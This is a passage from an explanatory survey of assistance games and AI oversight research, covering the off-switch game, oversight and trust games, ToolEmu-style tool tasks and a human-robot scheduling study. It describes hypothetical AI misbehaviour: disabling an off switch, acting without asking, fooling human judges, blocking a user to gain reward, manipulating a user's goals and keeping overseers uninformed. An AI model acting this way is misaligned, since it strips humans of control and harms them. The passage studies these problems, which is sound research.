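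The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward maximizers the worst. This agrees with the kitchen experiments, in which cooks that had practiced with ideal partners did badly with people. In 1,000 games with the chosen piKL model, the final assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179.

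### Sixteen people and three assistants

Sixteen people then tried the final assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert who, like the assistants, couldn't see the blueprint. The order of the last four rounds varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had.

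On a five-point scale, people gave AssistanceZero an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 ± 0.4, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitator and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the expert (90% confidence intervals). Its lead over the imitator is therefore clear. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

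The comparison with imitation is less informative than the ratings suggest. The imitator first learned to predict a builder's actions, without seeing the blueprint, from 10,000 simulated games. But it then had only nine recorded games to learn how an expert assistant behaves. With thousands of these recordings, it might have done much better.

Laidlaw and colleagues want to use the same approach for language models, in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, so the model can earn reward by fooling the people who judge it. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's goal rather than on anyone's approval. For example, a coding assistant could earn its reward by passing tests that the simulated user can't see, which would reward it for fixing bugs the user hasn't noticed. For tasks without such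 tests, they propose using another language model as the judge, but a model might learn to fool that judge too.

A designer can easily undo the shared reward. To reduce the noise for PPO, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped slightly. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting. Suppose ten blocks are missing and the person and the assistant would each place five. By misplacing two blocks, the assistant could wall the person in and then place all ten itself. Its own reward would rise from 5 to 8, while the team's would fall from 10 to 8. Under the shared reward, the assistant has no reason to do this. The blueprint is the human's under either reward, so authority over the goal doesn't by itself protect a person's freedom to act.

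### Agreeing on what an action means

AssistanceZero learns to respond to a human who behaves in a fixed way. Real users also adapt to their assistants, and a user and an assistant may have to work out together what the user's actions mean. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a pair can do this over many rounds. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward.

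A human policy picks one of M_H actions for each of N goals, so there are M_H^N human policies. An assistant policy picks one of M_A responses to each human action, so there are M_A^(M_H) assistant policies. With ten goals and ten actions for each agent, there are 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 joint policies. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight:

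regret = α × (reward of the best joint policy) − (reward the pair earned)

They give efficient algorithms for which this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best joint policy would earn 0.9 per round, the pair's average is guaranteed to approach at least 0.57. The regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing new policies, the regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

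A small example shows why this is difficult. A person wants one of six rooms, all equally likely, and can signal the assistant by showing a red or a green lamp. The assistant can then fetch one of three kits. Kit A suits rooms 1 to 4, kit B suits rooms 1, 2 and 5, and kit C suits rooms 3, 4 and 6. Because there are only two signals, the assistant can choose between at most two kits. Kit A is the best single choice, but pairing it with B or C covers only five rooms, while B and C together cover all six.

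Choosing which kits to assign to the signals is the maximum coverage problem, which means picking a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Computer scientists already knew that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Any efficient algorithm that beat this fraction in every assistance game could also beat it for coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The positive result uses the diminishing returns in the same problem. Each additional kit adds less the more kits the assistant already has, and functions with this property are relatively easy to maximize approximately.

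The 63% is a worst-case floor, and many games will be easier. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, the assistant sees the reward after every round, and any changes in the goal between rounds follow a sequence fixed in advance. If an opponent can choose each goal after seeing how the pair has played so far, no learning algorithm can guarantee matching the best fixed joint policy. With three goals and two signals, such an opponent can hold the pair to a success rate of one half, while the best fixed joint policy would have succeeded at least two-thirds of the time.

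### One block as a message

Sometimes a single action is enough to reveal the human's goal. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the human in an assistance game has a reason to act informatively, because the robot then becomes more helpful. A human who does this is called pedagogic. A robot is called pragmatic if it interprets the human's actions as deliberate messages, and literal if it assumes the human acts as they would alone.

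Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show the difference this makes with a robot that helps a person build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

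Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20%. The person wants that shape and places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Bayes' rule raises the probability only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape, so nothing the person can do leads to the wide one.

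In general, if the initial probability is b, the literal robot's belief can't rise above 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes the person is. If b is below 1/3, this limit is below one half, so the person can't correct the robot.

A pragmatic robot considers what a person would do if they were expecting a literal robot. Assume that the literal robot is slightly noisy and sometimes picks the less promising action. The person's expected rewards are then:

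| Person's block | Person wants the wide shape | Person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Somebody who wants the tall shape should therefore start on top, so a block at the side must mean that the human wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot becomes 100% certain of this and puts its own block at the side. The human gives up nothing by signalling this way, because people who want the tall shape do just as well by starting on top.

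Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning gives an optimal joint policy whenever every goal has its own signal and signaling does not reduce reward. The computation takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions, and robot actions. These conditions require at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft task falls far short of this, with about 20,000 actions and over 10^400 possible goals, so no single block could identify the house.

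### When the human model is wrong

A pragmatic robot can go wrong if the person isn't trying to signal their goal. Suppose that people want the tall shape 80% of the time and place the third block as if they were alone. The literal robot always completes the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot misreads everyone who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, so it is right only 60% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who understand the convention.

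Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic robots give people more control even if the robots' model of the human is inaccurate. The example supports this in an important sense, because a person who notices that a block at the side produces the wide shape can then get either shape, while experience does not help with the literal robot. The reply is strongest for machines that people use often. A literal robot may work better for a stranger who uses it only once.

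The Minecraft experiment is encouraging about human models in general, because a model based on 18 games by five people produced an assistant that helped 16 others. Such a model doesn't have to assume that people are rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a simulation that robots learned best from a teaching human when they allowed for some mistakes. But the test houses in the Minecraft experiment came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant might have been much less helpful to someone who wanted to build a ship.

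People may also not yet know what they want. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a researcher highlights a finding from a study of assistance: an assistant should model how people learn their own preferences. A person might try a red brick and then a gray one to see which looks better. An assistant that treats the first brick as a settled choice will build a red wall. The researcher also worries that the study's setting was too simple to be interesting.

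### When there is no fixed goal

Each participant in the Minecraft study had a single goal, set by a blueprint. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that human values generally aren't like this. An assistance game assumes a function that assigns a number to every outcome. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no such function can represent them completely.

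One reply is to keep several reward functions and rule out only those options that are worse in every respect. If one house design is both cheaper and more beautiful than another, the assistant can prefer it without an exchange rate between cost and beauty. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but points out that the assistant must still choose among the remaining options, either by applying hidden weights, by choosing arbitrarily, or by asking the human every time, which doesn't scale. How serious this problem is depends on how often real choices involve such trade-offs. Asking about the few difficult ones seems manageable when designing a house, but not when moderating millions of posts.

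Spizzirri also argues that behavior can't settle what people ought to want. The passenger who stops for a doughnut may value doughnuts or may be giving in to temptation, and the stop looks the same either way. A model of the passenger can include temptation, but then the designer has decided which choices count as mistakes. Observing more behavior won't remove the need for that decision, though asking the passenger in advance might help.

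The objection is weaker against limited tools. Spizzirri grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded task that people monitor, and the Minecraft assistant's task fits that description well. The objection also applies to specifications that have stopped changing, whereas the assistant in an assistance game keeps revising its belief about θ. But θ itself stays fixed in the original model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change between rounds, as long as the changes don't depend on what the players do.

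An assistant that people use every day will probably influence what they want. If the model represents this by making θ part of the state, the assistant may gain by changing the goal. Suppose a person wants a tower, which the team would finish 60% of the time, but the assistant could get them to want a hut, which the team would finish 95% of the time. Either building is worth 10 if the person wants it. If the reward depends on what the person wants at the end, the expected reward is 9.5 for the hut and 6 for the tower, so the assistant should change the person's mind. The hut would be worth nothing under the original goal. The shared reward therefore gives the human authority over the goal only if the designer has also decided which of the person's goals counts.

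## A machine that a human can stop or correct

The Minecraft assistant accepted corrections because they were evidence about its goal. The most drastic correction is to switch a machine off, which the machine has a reason to avoid whatever its goal is. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot built only to fetch coffee might therefore disable its off switch, even though it places no value on its own survival.

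*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-round assistance game to find out when a robot would leave its off switch enabled. It concludes that the robot should do so if it is unsure what the human wants and expects the human to use the switch sensibly.

### Act, switch off or ask

The robot moves first. It can take an action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U but can't specify it for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. Both receive the same reward.

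A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. For every possible value of U, this is at least as good as acting, which yields U, and at least as good as switching off, which yields 0. The same must then be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive and could also be negative.

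Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is still best even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, because acting then yields 9.7 on average and waiting yields 9.9.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would yield −1 in the first example, halfway between the values of acting and switching off. A random shutdown yields a weighted average of those two values, so waiting for it can never yield more than the better one. A robot that models the human's choice as random therefore has no reason to keep the switch.

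### How much error the robot should tolerate

Real people press the wrong button sometimes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off only if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the robot should switch itself off without asking. The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident in the action:

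| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting | Waiting is best if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never strictly best |

In the last row, waiting is only as good as acting if the human never errs, and worse otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any robot that is certain of U.

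A machine can be right to ignore a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler would be poor at judging whether something was wrong.

People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To capture this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human allow an action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human wrongly stops the action worth +10 about 27% of the time but wrongly allows the one worth −20 only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.4. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the better alternative is

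σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with the action's value U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgment, which is large when the robot is uncertain and the human responds strongly to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

The robot is most useful when its uncertainty is exactly what Bayes' rule implies. A designer could try to make it defer more by making it less sure than its evidence justifies, but a robot that ignores its evidence is bad at choosing which of several actions to propose. In simulations, the loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

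In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues object that the normal distribution and this formula for human error are unrealistic. They solve the game for any belief and any pattern of errors, and find that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, so the basic trade-off doesn't come from the particular formulas.

### Wrong beliefs and other sources of information

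The robot compares its options using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an objection by Ryan Carey that a robot with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even though it is trying to help. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the true probability is 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates 9.7 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and waiting 5.3, so it would have been better to wait for the human's judgment.

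In the game, the human is also the only source of further information about U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this matters. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time, so that waiting is worth 3.2. If the robot could instead run a test that is right 95% of the time, following the test would be worth 5.3. The robot should then act without asking after a good result and switch itself off after a bad one. If the human might press the switch before the test finished, the robot would do better to disable the switch first.

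*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out a more basic problem. The off-switch result depends on building a robot that maximizes the human's utility, which the paper calls "a difficult open problem". The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown. The off-switch game can't do this for every goal, because a robot that wasn't trying to maximize the human's utility would gain nothing from learning what the human wants.

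### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything relevant, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees only part of the situation. The paper's first example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the machine has a piece of code that suits only one of them. The human knows which version the computer runs, and the machine knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

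| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a human with version 1.0 expects −1 from running the code and refuses, while one with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average reward is 1. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the highest possible. So even a machine that shares the goal of a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking that human.

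If the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always ask without loss. If the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. This holds even if neither knows the full state. It may seem to follow that giving the human more information would make the machine ask more often, but Garber and colleagues found a counterexample. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

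| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can read only the first digit of the version, the machine should always ask. The human then agrees only when the version is 2.0, and the average reward is 1. If the human can read the whole number, the machine should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The human then refuses only when the version is 1.0, which avoids the −5 and raises the average to 4/3. If the machine also asked about code A, the human could no longer infer from a request that the code is B, and so could not refuse only in the case that gives −5.

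Taking information away from the machine, or letting it send messages, can also make it ask the human less often. A machine that can report everything it has seen can always leave the decision to the human. But when the set of messages is limited, adding one more message can turn a machine that always asks into one that almost never does. Better information or communication never lowers the best reward the pair can achieve, but achieving that reward may involve asking less.

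All this assumes that the human understands what a request implies. Garber and colleagues also study a human who decides as if the machine hadn't asked. In experiments with other games, people who can't coordinate beforehand often reason to about this depth. More information for such a human can lower the team's reward, which could give the machine a reason to keep the human less informed.

A machine that bypasses the human only when this raises the human's own payoff may still be a worry. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, so a designer may want to give up some payoff for more deference. Nayebi (2025) takes this route in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adding separate utilities to the machine's objective, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes later options. In the file example,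 a machine that may never run code unasked can switch itself off when it has legacy code and ask about modern code. This earns 1.25, which is 0.5 less than it could earn without that restriction.

### A robot that knows the shelf is broken

A request is useless if the human won't act on it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how this can happen in a warehouse where a robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot can sense whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but the human operator on the floor can't. The operator knows how much each outcome matters, which the robot doesn't.

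| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is broken | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item falls | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |

The attempt is worth −840 on average if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken, and so values the attempt at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

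This time the bracket is broken, and the robot knows it. It can ask the operator to check the plan, with a penalty of 100 for the interruption. But if the operator ignores what the request implies, their estimate stays at +49 and they let the robot go ahead. The robot predicts this, so it grabs the item without asking and avoids the penalty. The accident happens even though both of them want to avoid it and the robot knows enough to prevent it. A right to stop the robot without being asked, like the driver's right to take the wheel, wouldn't help this operator either, because they think the attempt is worthwhile.

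The problem is solved if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the probability that the bracket is broken from 30% to 100%. The expected value of the attempt falls from +49 to −840, so the operator stops the attempt.

The robot should ask even though it doesn't know exactly what the operator values. It assigns a 50% probability to the values in the table and a 50% probability to the operator wanting the item even with a broken bracket. When the bracket is broken, asking gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. The bracket breaks in 30% of attempts, so asking when it breaks is worth 0.3 × 320 = 96 per attempt. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that the operator minds the broken bracket is above 100/840, or about 12%.

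This threshold doesn't depend on how common broken brackets are, because the request settles whether this one is broken. An operator who ignores what the request means steps in only if they already think the chance of a broken bracket is above 430/1270, or about 34%. Tong describes the gap between the two rules as what is lost when requests aren't credible. This gap also puts reliable robots at a disadvantage. If 40% of brackets were broken, the operator would value the attempt at −78 and stop the robot when asked, but at 30% they would let it continue despite the request.

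The robot's requests are credible only if it doesn't make them too often. If it asked before every attempt, the operator would learn nothing from a request. Suppose 5% of brackets are broken, and the robot asks about all of those and some of the sound ones. Once it asks about more than roughly 10% of the sound ones, a request no longer raises the operator's estimate that the bracket is broken above 34%, and even an operator who reasons correctly will let the robot proceed.

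### How the operator's trust changes

The operator can also learn from experience. Tong's multi-round model assumes that the robot's hidden condition persists, so each outcome is evidence about the next attempt. In the warehouse, one attempt is enough to learn from. A toppled stack or a fallen item proves that the bracket is broken. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one, so it raises the operator's estimate that the bracket is broken from 30% to 46%. But the team loses 840 on average by learning this way.

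Subtler faults take longer to notice. Let L be the distance between the operator's current estimate and the threshold for stepping in, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Let η be the average amount one outcome moves the log-odds in the right direction, and M the most a single outcome can move them. If every outcome is possible in both conditions, the expected number of attempts before the operator starts to step in is between L/η and (L + M)/η. Suppose a fault makes rough picks happen 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the operator starts with an estimate of 5% and steps in above 34%. On average, the robot would make between 22 and 28 harmful attempts first.

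The robot can shorten this by asking now to influence the operator's later decisions. Tong models an operator who lets the current attempt go ahead but remembers the request. If the robot asks only when there is a fault, the operator is certain of the fault by the next round. The request lowers the robot's reward by 100 without preventing the first accident, so asking requires a slightly higher probability that the operator minds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises from 12% to 13%.

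This compares a robot that asks in every round with one that never asks. The robot that always asks is wasteful, because it keeps asking even if the operator turns out not to mind the accident. Tong doesn't work out the best mix of asking and letting the operator learn from outcomes. The model also has no physical state that carries over from one attempt to the next, so the exact results don't yet extend to cases such as a blocked aisle, which would make the second attempt different from the first.

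### Playing, asking, trusting and overseeing

Tong took the idea of costly requests from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which each step does affect the next. The machine starts with a fixed policy, perhaps an unsafe one, that proposes an action at each step. The machine then chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and at the same moment the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

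| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| Machine asks | Proposed action | Human keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the machine down |

The original off-switch game is the special case with one step, a human who always oversees, and no option to replace the action. In the general game, both players see the full state, so they have to learn when oversight is worthwhile rather than deal with differences in what they know. Oversight has an effect only if both choose it.

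The main theorem applies if this is a potential game. That means there is a single function Φ of the joint policy, the potential, that tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that each player's value V is the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy:

V_M = Φ(π_M, π_H) + G_M(π_H)

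V_H = Φ(π_M, π_H) + G_H(π_M)

M is the machine and H is the human. The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" assumption, that G_H doesn't fall when the machine switches from asking to playing in some state. This means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these conditions, if such a switch doesn't lower the machine's value, it doesn't lower the human's value either.

In the proof, the human's policy stays the same, so G_M does too, and any change in V_M must come from Φ. If V_M hasn't fallen, neither has Φ. The change in the human's value is the change in Φ plus the change in G_H, and neither of these is negative. For example, if the machine gains 3 by playing and not being interrupted is worth 1 to the human, the human gains 4. If the human instead had a separate reason to value the request at 5, they would lose 2, but the assumption rules this case out.

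### How much the theorem covers

Overman and Bayati mainly meet these conditions by giving both players the same reward. Then Φ is their shared value, and G_M and G_H are zero. But this makes the theorem immediate, because its premise and its conclusion are both that the change doesn't lower the shared value.

They also propose a version in which a human who oversees a machine that asks always shuts it down, the interruption itself lowers only the human's reward, and the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the machine. For a single decision, this is a potential game only if the action is worth exactly the same to both, though the interruption can still affect the human alone. The action goes ahead under three of the four pairs of choices. A player who moves alone from one of these pairs to another doesn't change their own reward, so Φ must be the same for all three.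 The machine can turn one of them into a shutdown by asking a human who oversees, and the human can turn another into a shutdown by overseeing a machine that asks. If the action is worth 4 to the machine and 6 to the human, Φ would have to fall by 4 in the first case and by 6 in the second, which is impossible because both start from the same value of Φ and end at the same pair.

Overman and Bayati prove an approximate result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a common reward, a switch to playing that benefits the machine lowers the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the values in one of their tests, this limit is 200, four times the penalty for a safety violation in that test.

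A second theorem covers the case with a common reward in more detail. The reward subtracts a penalty for every unsafe action and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. If some joint policy is completely safe, then one policy has the lowest expected oversight penalty of all the safe policies, and neither player can lower that penalty alone without risking an unsafe action. The theorem gives the designer a policy to aim for, but it doesn't guarantee that learning will find it.

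### Lava and smart locks

The first experiment used a 10 × 12 grid in which a machine had learned to reach a goal along dirt paths. Overman and Bayati then put lava across the paths in three places without retraining the machine's original policy, which took it through all three. The human could recognize lava but didn't know where the goal was, so oversight replaced the proposed step with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

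Each player learned separately by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players intervened about half the time at first and 28% of the time at the end, mostly near the lava. The machine still reached the goal, so even a human who is worse at the task can make the machine safer. In a variant where the penalty was 0.5 for the human to oversee and 0.05 for the machine to ask, the machine asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, again without violations.

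The larger experiment used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user hosting a party from 8 p.m. wants the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email. The assistant might misidentify the guests, or leave them with permanent access because the user gave no end time. If it acts alone, the probability of a violation is 0.8 at the first of these steps and 0.75 at the second. Each violation carries a penalty of 40, and finishing the task brings a reward of 30. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3.

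A machine that never asks therefore has an expected reward of 30 − 0.8 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32. Asking at every step yields about −18, because the interruptions add up. The paper's figure for asking at only the two risky steps is about 21, but this counts only half of the interaction penalties and leaves out a 30% chance that oversight ends the task early for a reward of 6. With these included, the value is between 10.5 and 12.6, depending on how the task ends, which is still clearly the best of the three.

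Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the machine and one as the human, on 114 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30. These are the averages over ten training runs:

| | Machine asks | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. Before training, both models already chose oversight at about 85% of risky steps, probably in part because they were instructed to do so when a task was ambiguous or risky. They also chose it at 40 to 50% of safe steps, so learning when oversight was unnecessary made up much of what they learned. After training, the model in one run still chose oversight at 19% of safe steps.

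These results show that two language models can learn to coordinate their choices without talking to each other. But unlike the driver who can grab the wheel, the human can't override a machine that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, and to study what makes a machine defer voluntarily. The rule also lets the machine decide whether the human's authority applies, so if it fails to recognize a risky step, even an attentive human can't intervene.

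The human in the tool-use tasks was also a language model, and its oversight always led to a safe result. Real overseers are less dependable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, and they often ran tests and inspected the output without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They found the defects much more often in some tasks than in others, but were about equally confident in all of them. If an overseer of the smart lock missed half of the problems with the guest list, the chance of a violation at that step would fall only from 80% to 40%. Then, unless the overseer stopped every doubtful task, no joint policy would be completely safe, and the second theorem wouldn't apply.

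## A workshop in which a human or a robot assigns the tasks

Most of the models so far fix who has authority and then work out how the machine should behave. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) instead describes an experiment that varied who had authority and measured the effects on the team. Two people and a robot assembled a Lego model in a simulated workshop.

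The model came as eight kits of parts. Somebody had to fetch each kit, which included checking its contents, and somebody had to build it. The participant could do both jobs, and so could an assistant, played by one of the researchers. The robot could only fetch, and it needed two minutes per kit. Each of 24 participants worked under three conditions, in varying order:

- The participant assigned all 16 jobs.
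- The participant chose their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- The robot assigned all the jobs.

In every condition, the robot decided the order of the jobs and told people when to start, so even in the first condition the participant had only partial authority over the schedule.

### Scheduling three kits

A version with three kits shows what the agent in charge has to work out. Suppose all three are at one station, which only one agent can use at a time. Ann, the participant, and Ben, the assistant, each take one minute to fetch a kit, and the robot takes two. Kit A takes four minutes to build, and kits B and C take two minutes each.

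| Plan | Time until the last kit is finished |
|---|---|
| The robot fetches everything, Ann builds A, and Ben builds B and C | 8 minutes |
| Ann fetches and builds A, Ben fetches B, the robot then fetches C, and Ben builds B and C | 6 minutes |
| The same assignment, but the robot fetches C first | 7 minutes |
| Ann builds A and B, and Ben builds only C | 7 minutes at best |

In the six-minute plan, Ann fetches A in the first minute and builds it by the end of the fifth. Ben fetches B in the second minute and builds it while the robot fetches C. He then builds C, finishing at the end of the sixth minute. No plan is faster. As the third row shows, even a good assignment can take longer than six minutes if the tasks are done in the wrong order.

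With three possible agents for each fetching job and two for each building job, there are 216 ways to assign the work for three kits and about 1.7 million for eight, ignoring the order of the jobs. The task also had a ten-minute limit between starting to fetch a kit and finishing it, and the team had to complete one particular kit before fetching another. Finding the best schedule under such time limits is NP-hard. The robot used a fast algorithm called Tercio, which finds an assignment that balances the workload, looks for a good order and then tries other assignments. The robot kept the best schedule from 25 attempts.

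### The robot plans faster, and people like it

The robot saved time mainly because it planned quickly. These are the average times in seconds:

| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

When the robot assigned the tasks, planning took 285 seconds less and assembly 62 seconds less than when the participant did. The saving in planning is very large, at about 1.9 standard deviations of the participants' planning times. The saving in assembly is moderate, at about 0.45 standard deviations of the differences within each person. The participants had never planned this work before, so they might have become much faster with practice.

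Gombolay and colleagues found that participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer shared control. One participant said that "planning for three agents was a headache for me", but another found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers.

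It is hard to tell whether people wanted to give up authority or just to avoid a chore, because a participant who wanted full control had to write out 16 assignments on a blank sheet of paper. In their first report of the experiment, a 2014 conference paper with the same title, Gombolay and colleagues mention that some participants suggested having the robot assign the jobs but letting a person override it. This would have preserved the person's authority with little effort, but the experiment didn't include it.

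People also gave themselves 11 to 12% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take. In the example with three kits, overloading Ann adds a minute.

A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader who pretended to write a schedule while Tercio produced the real one. People reported more mutual trust and respect with this co-leader than with the robot. But giving the co-leader authority changed people's ratings less than giving it to the robot had. With the human, only the ratings of the team's performance and speed differed significantly between conditions. The preference for ceding authority may therefore depend on whether a human or a robot receives it.

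### What a 90-minute session leaves out

Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. This recommendation goes further than their evidence, which comes from students and young professionals who took part in a single session of about 90 minutes. They acknowledge that factory workers, whose jobs a robot might threaten, could react differently, and that preferences might change over months or years.

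The sessions also had no serious consequences. In a factory, whoever assigns the work may have to answer for a late order or an injury. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) studies how people divide responsibility with an AI system when a loan decision turns out badly, but its participants only imagine the situation and don't have to explain a real loss to an employer.

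Rare failures are another problem. The robot saved just under six minutes per session, so a bad schedule that stopped production for ten hours would cancel the time saved in about 100 sessions. If such failures happened once in 100 sessions, 24 robot-made schedules would probably contain none.

The experiment also could not measure any loss of skill. A worker who has let the robot plan for a year may be slower to notice a bad schedule, or unable to write a good one when the robot breaks down. Testing this would require following the same people for a long time and occasionally asking them to plan without the robot.

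### A manager above both drivers

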